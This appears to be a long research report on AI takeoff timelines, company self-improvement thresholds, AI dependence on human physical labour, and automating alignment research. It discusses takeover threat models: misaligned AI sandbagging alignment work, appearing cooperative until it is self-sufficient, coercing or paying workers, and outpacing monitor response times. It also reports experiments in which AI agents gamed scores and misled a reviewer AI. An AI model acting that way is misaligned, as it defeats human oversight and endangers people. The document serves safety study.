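The dates in AI 2027 are on the fast side. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, one of the authors, suggested reading it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario. He and his coauthors thought the events of 2027 could plausibly happen about five times slower or faster, and Davidson and Houlden's model gives roughly 20% odds to an intelligence explosion faster than the AI 2027 authors' median. The scenario shows what a group of careful forecasters found plausible in 2025, but no experiment supports its pairing of particular AI loyalties with particular research speedups.

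### The thresholds in company safety frameworks

AI companies have written versions of this view into their rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for what it calls AI self-improvement.

A model reaches "High" if its impact is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. OpenAI must then protect the model from theft. The company treats this threshold as an early warning, and by then it should have made significant progress on the safety research and security it will need later.

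OpenAI rates a model "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research, and names two signs of this. The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, made "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024". That pace, for example one generation every four weeks, would have to last for several months.

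At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security. Like the forecasters, it reasons that new capabilities and risks, including losing control of the AI, could appear faster than its current oversight could find and deal with them.

According to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the first version of the framework had four levels (Low, Medium, High and Critical), and the second kept only the top two. OpenAI also used to group self-improvement with an AI's ability to act for long periods without direction and to copy itself and survive, in a category called Model Autonomy. In 2025 it made self-improvement its own category and moved the other abilities to a list for further research, so it now has a formal threshold for AI that speeds up research but not for AI that could survive on its own after escaping.

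*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that a High rating for self-improvement triggers only security controls, while a High rating for hacking also triggers safeguards against misuse and probably against misalignment. Security controls protect the model from theft, but they do much less to reveal whether the model is corrupting the research it helps with.

*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI never defines what counts as a superhuman research scientist, although AI already outperforms people at some narrow research tasks. OpenAI also hasn't defined the safeguards that would let it resume work after reaching the Critical threshold. Outside organizations tested GPT-5.5 for biological, hacking and other risks, but not for self-improvement, so OpenAI alone judged how close the model was to that threshold.

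Anthropic and Google DeepMind set similar thresholds in their 2025 policies. The lower threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was AI that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher. At that point, the policy called for protection against theft and a written case that the company had dealt with the risks of a misaligned model. The higher threshold was AI that could fit about two years of progress, at the average rate from 2018 to 2024, into one year, and there the policy called for security strong enough to resist states. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy.

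The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set two thresholds for AI that contributes to AI research. The first was AI that substantially accelerates AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. The second was AI that could do the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a similar cost. The company recommended tighter security for the second.

The table places these thresholds on the scales used earlier. Each placement is approximate, since the companies compare with different years.

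| Threshold | What it names | Rough equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | A mid-career engineer's help for every researcher | Coding uplift of about 2 |
| Anthropic 2025, lower | An entry-level researcher's whole job | Between 3x AI and 10x AI |
| Anthropic 2025, higher | Overall progress about 2 times as fast | 3x AI or somewhat above |
| Google DeepMind 2025, acceleration | Progress 2 times as fast, as an example | 3x AI or somewhat above |
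| OpenAI, Critical, lagging indicator | Overall progress 5 times as fast | 10x AI or somewhat above |
| Google DeepMind 2025, automation | The work of any team improving AI | Close to a Superhuman AI Researcher |
| OpenAI, Critical, leading indicator | A superhuman research scientist | Superhuman AI Researcher |

OpenAI's two signs of Critical can therefore appear some time apart. In *AI 2027*, total progress reaches about 5 times its usual speed in June, when research would still slow by half without the human staff. Cotra's test counts AI research as fully automated only if losing the human staff would slow it by less than 25%, so the research in June doesn't pass.

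OpenAI has already had to apply a Critical threshold, though for hacking, not research. In August 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face and early signs suggested that its Astra model might have reached that threshold, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it meant to release. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. Some work on Astra continued under the strictest security, while much of the rest waited for safer computing environments.

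Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was revising the framework, most of which dated from 2023. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) still used the existing thresholds to confirm the Critical rating and set out the safeguards for releasing the model. In this case, reaching Critical led to a partial slowdown while OpenAI worked out the missing safeguards. If OpenAI handled Critical self-improvement the same way, any research that continued could yield months of progress in a few weeks.

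OpenAI also wants to reach this threshold. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (2026) lists among its main goals building an automated AI researcher, working with it on alignment, and finding ways to keep people involved. The company is counting on this kind of AI to help with alignment, but under its own framework, the arrival of such AI should halt further development until the safeguards exist.

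### Why the same speedup can be safe or dangerous

A speedup measures how fast AI is improving, but the danger threshold is a level of ability relative to countermeasures, so the speedup alone isn't enough to determine how far AI is from that threshold.

Suppose that effective compute normally grows tenfold a year at each of two companies. At the first, AI makes progress five times faster, but its best model is a factor of a thousand below the danger threshold. At the second, AI gives no speedup, but its best model is only a factor of three below. The first company crosses the threshold in about seven months and the second in under six, so a rule based on the speed of progress would stop only the company that crosses later.

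The duration of a speedup also matters. A tenfold speedup that lasts a month produces ten months of ordinary progress, while a threefold speedup that lasts two years produces six years of it. OpenAI's requirement that the pace continue for several months excludes short bursts, but its threshold would miss the threefold speedup, even though that one produces more total progress.

Oversight can speed up too. If a company takes three months to test a model, at the ordinary pace its newest model has about 1.8 times the effective compute of the one it has just finished testing. At five times the pace, the newest model has about 18 times as much, and the test results may no longer apply. But if AI also helps the company test five times faster, the factor falls back to 1.8. This argument depends on the speed of progress relative to the speed of checking, and a threshold of 5 doesn't account for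 the speed of checking.

Some kinds of checking are easier to speed up than others. In the monitoring system that OpenAI described in August, software watches the model's internal activity and passes suspicious cases to other AIs. The system uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, so it can grow with the AI workforce. The company aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to confirm a false alarm or pause the work. An AI that thinks 50 times as fast as a person, like Agent-4, could do about two days' worth of thinking in that hour.

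OpenAI has another set of thresholds that don't depend on speed. The tiers for loss of control in its May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* are based on how well a model performs and how well it can hide what it is doing. A Tier 2 model is broadly equivalent to a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, even when people monitor its written reasoning. A Tier 3 model surpasses the best experts at most complex projects and might gain resources despite active attempts to stop it.

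Tier 3 is much closer to this report's danger threshold than any speedup is, and a model could reach it while its company's research was progressing at the normal pace. OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have since called for similar limits, on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026). Such limits would apply however slowly a company approached them.

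### The case for measuring speed anyway

The usual defense of a speed threshold is that companies can measure how fast AI is progressing, but not how close an AI is to being able to take over. They can measure speed from the dates of new models, their benchmark scores and the computing power that went into them. But in the example of the two companies, nobody would know which company's AI was a factor of a thousand below the takeover threshold and which was a factor of three below it. A company can't safely let an AI attempt a takeover to find out, and an AI that wanted to succeed later would have reason to do badly on any weaker test.

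OpenAI's choice of risk categories reflects this. It formally tracks a risk only if it can measure the relevant ability and describe a plausible route to severe harm, among other conditions. It keeps long-term autonomy, self-copying and sabotage of safeguards on its research list because they don't yet meet these conditions. Its loss-of-control tiers are also exploratory, except for the risks connected with self-improvement.

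This is a good reason to watch the speed of research, but OpenAI describes the acceleration it fears as hard to track. A company that suddenly gets more chips will also produce models faster, so it has to separate the effect of the AI from the effect of the hardware. Measurement also takes time. With a new generation every four weeks, about three would arrive during three months of confirmation. In *AI 2027*, a company that started measuring in June would finish in September, when Agent-4 was already at work.

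The AI could also distort the measured speedup. Agent-4 holds back on research that would lead to its own replacement, so OpenBrain would measure a smaller speedup than the AI could achieve. A speed threshold is therefore more reliable before the AI starts scheming than afterward.

Both problems favor a lower threshold. At twice the usual pace, six months' worth of progress happens during three months of confirmation, compared with 15 months' worth at five times the pace. The AI doing the research is also weaker at the lower threshold and less likely to be able to hide its abilities. But a lower threshold would cause more false alarms, because a good year for chips or a single lucky discovery could double the pace. A company could accept false alarms more easily if it responded to them by slowing down and testing more, and halted completely only on stronger evidence.

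## The view that danger begins only when AI can run the physical economy

The company thresholds all concern work that AI does on computers. An AI that did all of a company's research would still depend on people to make its chips, run its power plants and repair its data centers. If those people died or stopped working, the AI would soon stop too. As long as it needs them to reach its goals, it has a strong reason not to kill or disable them. On this view, the decisive milestone comes when AI no longer needs people for physical work, which may be years after it takes over AI research.

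Much of the case for this view comes from the work of Cotra, who has described the milestone in the most detail. She doesn't hold the view in its strict form, because she thinks AI could take control earlier.

### Automating the production of AI

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra applies the milestones of adequacy, parity and supremacy to AI production as well as to AI research. The production chain includes chip factories, the equipment in them, and power plants. Production reaches adequacy when machines could keep some of it going without people, parity when losing the AI would hurt it more than losing the people, and supremacy when it would rise if the people left.

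Redwood Research gives her median dates for parity as early 2030 in research and mid-2032 in production. She expected supremacy in research up to a year after parity, so AI would then have only about a year and a half to reach parity in production, which is very fast for heavy industry.

Her reason is that the AIs at the end of this process would need orders of magnitude less data than today's systems to learn a new skill, because AI companies at research parity would in effect have millions of researchers instead of thousands. These AIs could learn to operate robots, mine ore and manufacture chips in much the same way as they learned everything else. She thinks the main tasks left after that would be to put AI in enough places and build enough machines for it to control.

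That last step could take much longer than the learning because robots are physical objects, as *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) points out. Denain and Rivière expect almost unlimited demand for a robot that could replace a manual worker at a fraction of the cost, so the money to build robots would probably be available.

Supremacy in production is a very late milestone. Cotra thinks AI at that point would beat people at practically any physical task with a measurable result, from mining ore to blowing something up. Every country would rely on a fully automated military, and AI could easily take over the world if it tried. Few people would dispute that AI would be dangerous by then, so the disagreement is about how much earlier the danger begins.

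Greenblatt's version of the milestone requires AI to reach parity in everything needed to maintain and improve the AI supply chain and to win wars, including strategy, logistics and weapons research. His median estimate is late 2034. Including war makes sense because an AI that could run every factory might still lose to an army that cut off its electricity.

### A self-sufficient AI population

Cotra proposed a related milestone, the *self-sufficient AI population*, in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. Some people were then claiming that artificial general intelligence already existed, and she wanted a target that was harder to water down. A self-sufficient AI population is a set of AIs, together with their chips, power plants and robots, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

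The milestone has a direct connection to extinction. A misaligned AI that killed everyone before reaching it would destroy itself too.

Self-sufficiency requires somewhat more than adequacy in production, because a self-sufficient population has to replace what wears out and have output left over for growth. Suppose AI runs on 100 million chips and a fifth of them fail each year. If factories without people could make 10 million chips a year, production would count as adequate, but the stock would shrink towards 50 million.

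At first, the AIs could grow by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Eventually they would have to expand physically, which would mean mining quartz, turning it into silicon wafers, etching the wafers into chips, and building data centers and power plants. They would also have to find new materials when the old ones ran short and protect themselves against events such as solar storms.

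Cotra thought that such a population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. She gives two reasons for expecting it so soon:

- AI ability is improving quickly. She expects large gains in general intelligence, while companies also work on automating physical tasks.
- Adoption would not take long. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years after AI had the necessary skills. The industry doesn't sell mainly to consumers under heavy regulation, and AI companies could buy or build the parts of the chain that automated too slowly.

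The second reason matters because the milestone depends on deployment as well as ability. An AI might be able to run a power plant through robots, but if people still did that work and no robots were in place, it might not be able to keep the grid going after those people died. Cotra expects companies to automate such work themselves, because that would make production faster and cheaper.

She also expects a period when nobody is sure whether AI is self-sufficient. AI would do most of the research and robots much of the physical work, but it would be hard to tell whether they could replace the few people still involved.

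### The debate with Timothy B. Lee

Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, thinks this will take much longer. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Lee in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra again said it was more likely than not within ten years. Lee put the chance of it happening within 20 years at less than 10%. His median was 50 years, and he gave a 10% or 20% chance that it would never happen.

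Lee bases his main argument on his reporting about robots. About six years before the debate, he saw Starship's delivery robots carrying lunches around a university and wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere, even though the hardware needed no breakthrough. Waymo's self-driving cars handled most situations years before they were reliable enough to use, and the company still needs years to build up its fleet.

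Humanoid robots have further to go. Lee thinks they cost too much, break too often, and have hands far less sensitive and precise than human ones. A human body, by comparison, can work for decades and heals when cut. He guesses that going from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion affordable robots would take 10 to 20 years.

Cotra replied that companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, and that poor software is the main reason they aren't very useful. If so, better AI would make the existing robots more useful right away. She also thought AI might skip robots like these and develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee conceded that smart enough AI would probably find something like this eventually, but thought it might take decades.

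Even if Cotra is right about software, the number of robots still matters. The table starts from an output of 10,000 humanoid robots a year, roughly the current output Cotra had in mind, and assumes that none break.

| Robots needed | Time if output doubles every year | Time if output triples every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 7 years | 5 years |
| 10 million | 10 years | 7 years |
| 100 million | 13 years | 9 years |
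| 1 billion | 17 years | 11 years |

Cotra thought that an AI civilization of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, which fits her figure of ten years if output doubles every year. Lee's guess of 10 to 20 years for 100 million to a billion robots also fits yearly doubling, but he would start counting only once there is a good prototype, which he thinks doesn't exist yet. The time needed also depends on how long robots last. If each lasted only a week, keeping 100 million at work would take 5.2 billion new ones a year, and output would have to double every year for about 20 years to reach that.

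Lee's second argument is about *tacit knowledge*, practical know-how that nobody has written down. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know things like which settings prevent a fault on a particular machine. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

Cotra's first answer was that companies will train AI on this work while the experts are still there, because doing so is profitable. Her second was that AI might become good enough at learning from textbooks and by trial and error to rediscover what it needed. If the first answer is right, the disappearance is a poor test, because the AIs would have been learning alongside the experts for years.

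Lee wasn't sure that automating chip factories would be so profitable. It would save wages, but the factories might not run much faster, and he suspected that most routine tasks were already automated. Cotra pointed out that AI companies want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can supply, so anything that makes new factories easier to build and staff is worth a lot.

That answer is weaker for the rest of the chain. Clara Collier, who moderated, asked why anyone would train AI specially for each of the thousands of less valuable jobs that supply the chip factories. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do them. Language models learned to write essays, answer history questions and program at around the same time, from very broad training, and she thinks physical skills will develop similarly.

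Lee expects cheap specialized machines to do most of each job instead, with a person carrying parts to them or fixing them when they break. That could automate 95% to 99% of the work and still leave people indispensable. A mine in Chile would need someone there to do the remaining work.

### What would show who is right

Cotra and Lee largely agreed on what to watch over the next two or three years. Cotra would watch how fast robot hands improve, how many humanoid robots companies make, and whether general-purpose robot software such as Google DeepMind's keeps getting better. If that software stagnated, she would expect the robot route to take longer. Lee would pay particular attention to cost and ease of repair. A rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots would make him think he was wrong, even if their hands were still clumsy.

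Cotra and Lee disagreed about specialized robots. Cotra would count any automation of mines, factories and power plants as progress towards self-sufficiency. If robotics progressed rapidly without many humanoid robots, Lee would take that as a sign that people will keep an essential role.

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher whose median forecast for full automation is 2040, expects AI to control robots well enough by 2027 to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). If he is right, that would support Cotra's claim that better software can make existing robot bodies useful, but it wouldn't show that the robots last long enough to be worth buying.

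Cotra would most like to know how many people the current AI population depends on. She guesses tens of millions, and wants someone to go through the whole production chain and track the number as it falls. At a million, AI would still depend on a large part of an industry, but if the number fell to a few thousand or a few hundred, she thinks a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough for a takeover.

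### Losing control without being replaced

The strongest objection to the view is that AI could take control of people while it still needs their labor. Human dictators have always depended on their subjects' work and ruled them anyway. In her January post, Cotra herself finds it plausible that AI could take over the world and keep control while people still do key physical tasks. She warns against waiting for self-sufficient AI before putting alignment and control measures in place.

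People lose control of AI when they can no longer stop or correct it, and AI replaces them when it no longer needs their work. Either can happen first. A self-sufficient AI industry could still obey its owners, and people could lose the ability to shut down an AI that still depends on human workers such as electricians.

In her predictions for 2026 in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra made separate forecasts for self-sufficient AI, which she gave a 2.5% chance by the end of the year, and unrecoverable loss of control, which she gave 0.5%. Loss of control counts as unrecoverable only if even a highly coordinated effort by the US military could neither destroy the AIs nor bring them back under control. An AI that depends on people could meet this definition only if enough of them kept working for it despite that effort.

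An AI might get people to do physical work by paying them. Jacobin's *Who Wants to Rent a Human?* (2026) describes Rent A Human, a company through which AI agents can hire people for physical tasks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, imagines an AI running on stolen computing power that pays people to wear special gloves. The AI could guide their work and collect data about how they did it. Clark isn't predicting this, but his scenario shows how an AI without robots could still get skilled physical work done.

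Persuasion and threats could have the same effect. In *AI 2027*, the misaligned AI gets people to build much of what it needs before it turns on them. Workers might not know whose plan they were serving, since a technician paid the usual wage to repair an electrical transformer has little reason to ask who is behind the work.

Lee accepts part of this view. He thinks an AI could direct a whole society through people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them. He estimates this would take tens of millions of people, and hopes they wouldn't put up with it. Their labor would give them power over the AI, but only if they recognized what was happening and enough of them refused together.

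The AI's need for workers also protects fewer people than it seems to. Tens of millions of workers would be around 1% of humanity or less. Those workers need food, medicine and much else that other people produce, so the AI would have reason to keep more people than that alive, but not to keep everyone alive or to leave anyone free.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, expects danger much sooner than the view implies. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down, and puts the risk of an AI takeover in that year nearer to 10% than 1%. Most of that risk comes long before the dates Cotra and Lee give for when AI can do without people. Christiano argues that even an AI trained entirely inside a data center could have abilities that people would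 have very little chance of controlling.

The time between people losing control and being replaced could also be short. In an 80,000 Hours interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo predicts that superintelligent AI would at first be limited by its inability to act in the physical world, but would then create a robot economy within months. It could convert car factories to make robots, perhaps coaching unskilled workers in the meantime. If he is right, an AI would need people's cooperation for only a few months. People might also willingly help with the conversion, because it would make them rich.

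### How the view changes the takeoff path

If this view is right, models that track only AI software put the end of the useful period too early. Full automation of AI research would give people AIs that are as good as the best human researchers but still depend on humans. Cotra's median dates for parity in research and parity in production are about two and a half years apart, and Greenblatt's median dates for research parity and his broader milestone are nearly four years apart. Subtracting the medians overstates both intervals. On Lee's forecast, the useful period could last for decades.

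It could also start sooner than those dates suggest. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Better AI may speed up robotics, but factories and mines take time to build. If automated research arrives three years earlier and automated production only one year earlier, the interval between them grows by two years.

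On this view, the last milestones in the software models would be poor indicators of danger. Davidson's 100%-AI covers only cognitive tasks, and the AI Futures Project's test for top-expert-dominating AI covers only remote jobs. An AI could meet both standards and still need people to fix a failed power line. A model of danger would have to include robots, factories and the number of people whom AI can't replace.

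People could also delay this kind of danger by keeping humans in essential jobs. For example, a government could limit the number of robots in power plants, which would be easier to check than what an AI has learned. Cotra expects companies to automate as fast as they can, so such limits would probably require regulation.

If people can lose control before AI can run the physical economy, however, the additional years are much less useful. The AIs doing alignment research might already be able to prevent people from acting on the results, and they would have strong reason to appear cooperative until they had enough robots. AI's physical dependence on people would still offer some protection, since it gives people a way to resist and gives the AI a reason to be careful. AI would therefore need to be more capable to be dangerous, but it could reach that point before it was self-sufficient.

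Software milestones may also be better guides to when danger begins than this view implies. Greenblatt's median dates for top-expert-dominating AI and for parity in the AI supply chain and war are both in 2034. If AI that outperforms every expert can automate factories almost as soon as it exists, a model that tracks only software could still give roughly the right date for danger.

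## Whether alignment research is automated as early as other AI research

More time before AI becomes dangerous helps only if AI can do alignment research in that time. Takeoff models forecast when AI research as a whole will be automated, so using them to predict when AI will be useful for alignment assumes that alignment research is automated as early as the rest. There is good reason to doubt this, because AI improves fastest at work whose results it or its developers can check, and much of alignment research has no agreed test of success.

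### AI does far more when it can check its own work

In early 2026, Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated the length of the longest software tasks that AI could complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a person. For tasks that were easy and cheap to check and needed few new ideas, his estimate was between a month and several years. That is around 20 times longer than on METR's tasks, while he had expected it to be only about 4 times longer.

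Greenblatt's explanation is that AI can write a set of tests, run them, fix whatever fails, and repeat until its budget runs out. It still makes bad decisions, but the tests expose them before they do much harm. Developers can also train AI on tasks like these, because a program can grade the results. He thinks AI does better on these tasks mainly because it can check its own work along the way. He sees a much smaller gap in performance between tasks that only developers can easily grade and tasks that are hard for anyone to grade.

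Greenblatt ran much the same setup on several kinds of work. On two software projects that might each take people 3 to 30 years of labor, AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. On small safety projects, it completed fairly straightforward pieces that would take a person a day to a few weeks. The biggest obstacle on the safety projects was poor judgment, since AI made somewhat bad choices or wrongly judged a result to be good. He thinks this judgment is improving much more slowly than the ability to carry out long tasks.

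He also tried a problem in ordinary AI research, improving something people had already optimized well. AI made between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress, even though the results were easy to check. It was not very good at finding ideas or choosing which ones to pursue.

In these runs AI did much less on research than on software, but about as well on safety research as on other AI research. The projects were too few and differed too much in difficulty to settle the question. Still, Greenblatt points out that most research at AI companies isn't easy to check either, because it needs expensive experiments or good judgment about ideas. Alignment research would lag behind other AI research only if it were even harder to check.

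### How well people can check each kind of alignment research

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In some fields, they mostly check whether a number went up, such as a benchmark score after a change in training method. In what he calls normal science, they ask whether a hypothesis fits the data, what it predicts, or whether a proof is correct. In conceptual research, they can only think about the answer, without experiments or proofs to rely on. Research on making AI more capable has many measures like benchmark scores to improve. Much of alignment research seems to him like normal science, and some of it is conceptual.

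For the question of timing, it helps to divide alignment research into four kinds.

- **Engineering** means building tools, training small models and running standard tests. People and AI can check most of it by running the code, so alignment research has no special disadvantage here.
- **Experiments with a clear score** include finding a training method that makes a model lie less often on a benchmark. Anyone can see whether the score improved. It is harder to tell whether the model also became more honest in situations that the benchmark doesn't cover.
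- **Interpretation of results** means deciding what an experiment implies, for example whether a test for deception that works on a small model would work on a much more capable one. Experts can disagree about this for years, and developers can't safely find out by letting the capable model do harm.
- **Conceptual work** includes deciding what to measure, predicting how future systems could fail, and judging whether a plan for supervising a superhuman AI makes sense. Carlsmith compares it to philosophy and futurism, where people have a weak record of reaching agreement.

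*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper by four researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that even tasks that look like engineering contain judgment calls. An AI that searches for misbehavior in another model has to decide which behaviors to look for, how to build a realistic situation, and how to read an ambiguous transcript. Errors in these small decisions affect the larger conclusions.

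The institute's researchers also explain why alignment can't rely on science's usual way of recovering from mistakes. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiments and a better theory forced them to abandon the idea. An equally mistaken belief about an AI's safety could lead a company to deploy the AI before anyone noticed the mistake.

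Agreement among many results can be much weaker evidence when the same error could affect them all. Suppose three tests would each miss a misaligned system 20% of the time. If their failures are independent, all three miss it 0.8% of the time. If half of each test's failures come from one assumption that all three share, they all miss it about 10% of the time. AI could produce hundreds of such tests without reducing that risk much, since copies of one model tend to make the same assumptions.

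Carlsmith takes some comfort in other fields having similar problems. Companies want AI to do biology and physics, not just raise benchmark scores, so they have a reason to get better at evaluating that work. But he still worries that safety skills will arrive late, because AI might automate capability research, which has clear scores, well before it is good at science in general. By the time it is good at science, an intelligence explosion could have used up much of the time for alignment research, and the AIs could be more likely to scheme.

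He adds that alignment is a young field, with few good examples to train on and few experts to give feedback. He expects any AI that could escape human control to be able to do alignment research as well as the best human researchers. The difficulty would be getting the AI to do that work and recognizing whether the work was good. A scheming AI could make this worse by doing its best on capability research while holding back on alignment, where people are less likely to notice.

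He proposes getting around the lag by automating the experimental part of alignment research first. Large numbers of AIs could then test methods for overseeing AI, detecting scheming and predicting how training carries over to new situations. Better methods would also help people evaluate AI's conceptual work. The plan could therefore still work if AI's conceptual skills arrived later, as long as the experimental work started early enough and produced trustworthy methods.

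### Experiments in which AI did alignment research

Two experiments in 2026 tested whether AI can already do the part of alignment research that has clear scores. The April experiment, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), gave AI agents a problem that resembles people supervising an AI smarter than they are. A weak model labels training examples and makes many mistakes. The agents must find a way to train a stronger model from those labels. The score is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would with correct labels.

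Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which could read each other's findings, reached 0.97 within five days at a cost of about $18,000. The conditions weren't equal, though. The agents worked 800 hours in total and could invent new methods, while the people only tuned existing ones. The agents could also submit answers for scoring without limit.

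The agents developed their methods by predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The best method also worked on mathematics and programming problems, but a second worked on mathematics and not on programming. The researchers then tried one of the better methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production systems, and gained half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they applied the method poorly, since they tried only one way of getting the model's judgments.

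The agents also raised their scores without solving the problem. On programming tasks, they ran the code to see which answers were right, so they needed neither the weak teacher nor the strong model. They worked out some hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers had tried hard to make the tasks resistant to cheating, but they predicted none of these tricks.

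In August, Chen and colleagues tried a similar approach on ten kinds of misbehavior, including deception, flattery and obeying malicious instructions hidden in a document. For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to retrain a small model. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip. A method's score was the fraction of the gap to perfect behavior that it closed, averaged over three to five benchmarks, with a score of zero if any benchmark failed to improve. The best methods scored from 26% for flattery to 96% for gaming a reward.

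The 28 people, who had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years, proposed methods for seven of the ten failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average. But the people could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents typically tested about 150 methods per failure and kept the best. With that many attempts, the top score is partly luck. For three of the seven failures, no human idea made any progress without also damaging the model's other abilities, so the agents had little to beat. Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct comparison of ability. They suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

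The gains carried over better than in April. For all ten failures, the agents' top method also improved behavior on a benchmark they had never seen, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents optimized for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over, so the result depended on people having several good benchmarks for the same failure.

Another version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), describes a test closer to real use. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score in automated audits of all ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full training, closed 72%. A staged plan needs this kind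 of step, in which one model helps align the next. However, Sonnet 5 was optimizing for the same audits that produced the score, and nobody tested whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

Cheating was rarer than one might expect from the April results. Chen and colleagues found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in most of those an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Some agents tried to mislead the AI that reviewed their plans, but none of those attempts reached the top three.

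AI can therefore already do a lot of alignment research where there is a good way to score the results, for about $4 an hour compared with the $150 that Anthropic paid its human researchers. Such work may in one respect be easier to automate than capability research, because a 30-minute run on one chip is enough to test an idea. Chen and colleagues doubt that tests will stay this quick, because harder failures may show up only after an AI has worked on something for days, which would make every test slow and expensive. Some failures also have no benchmark yet, so agents have no score to improve. Wen and colleagues say the bottleneck is moving from having and testing ideas to designing the evaluations.

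### AI on open-ended research questions

Claude Opus 4.8, which beat experienced researchers in August, did badly when it had to decide for itself what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave it the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade its work. One question, from researchers at the AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, which is close to alignment research. The other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving unfamiliar data.

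The agents had six days, $3,000 for AI and additional money for chips. They did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, without help. But the graders clearly rejected both papers, giving 2 out of 6 to the one on personas and 1 out of 6 to the other.

Both agents began with reasonable ideas, similar to those the human authors had started with, but gave up the most ambitious ones within ten hours because of small, weak experiments. The agent working on personas had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent.

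AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the study. AI seemed able to recognize weak research but not to turn it into good research, which is a different problem from the one Carlsmith emphasizes. However, Kirgis and colleagues caution that a reviewer that rejects everything would have produced the same record.

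The paper on personas scored no worse than the one with little connection to safety, which suggests that AI has difficulty with open-ended research in general. Two papers are too few to be sure, and the graders knew that AI had done the work. Repeating one test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures.

Results are similar for research on other AI topics. In *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026), agents read the earlier literature and proposed ideas, which the experimenters compared with what human researchers did next. The agents' best ideas matched 42% of the points about which problem to study but only 12% of the points about method. A different method isn't necessarily worse, so these figures measure similarity to the human work more than quality.

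*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) bears more directly on alignment because it studied the creation of new benchmarks. It found that people still play a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with the ideas. If designing evaluations is now the bottleneck for automated alignment research, AI still needs people to get past it.

### Research taste with and without a right answer

Takeoff models often treat research taste as one skill. An early attempt to measure it, *TastyBench*, ranked papers by how quickly they gained citations, which depends on fashion as well as quality. Newer evaluations suggest that AI's taste depends heavily on whether the research has a checkable result.

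In August 2026, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project described preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which evaluates research taste on tasks with verifiable outcomes. In these results, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts. Halstead's colleague Lifland raised his estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves, partly because of this evaluation.

The same model performed at about chance when judging proposals for AI safety research. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten safety researchers to score 135 AI-written proposals, then used the scores to build a test of 92 pairs in which a researcher clearly preferred one proposal. Other researchers agreed with that preference an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and every other model was close to chance.

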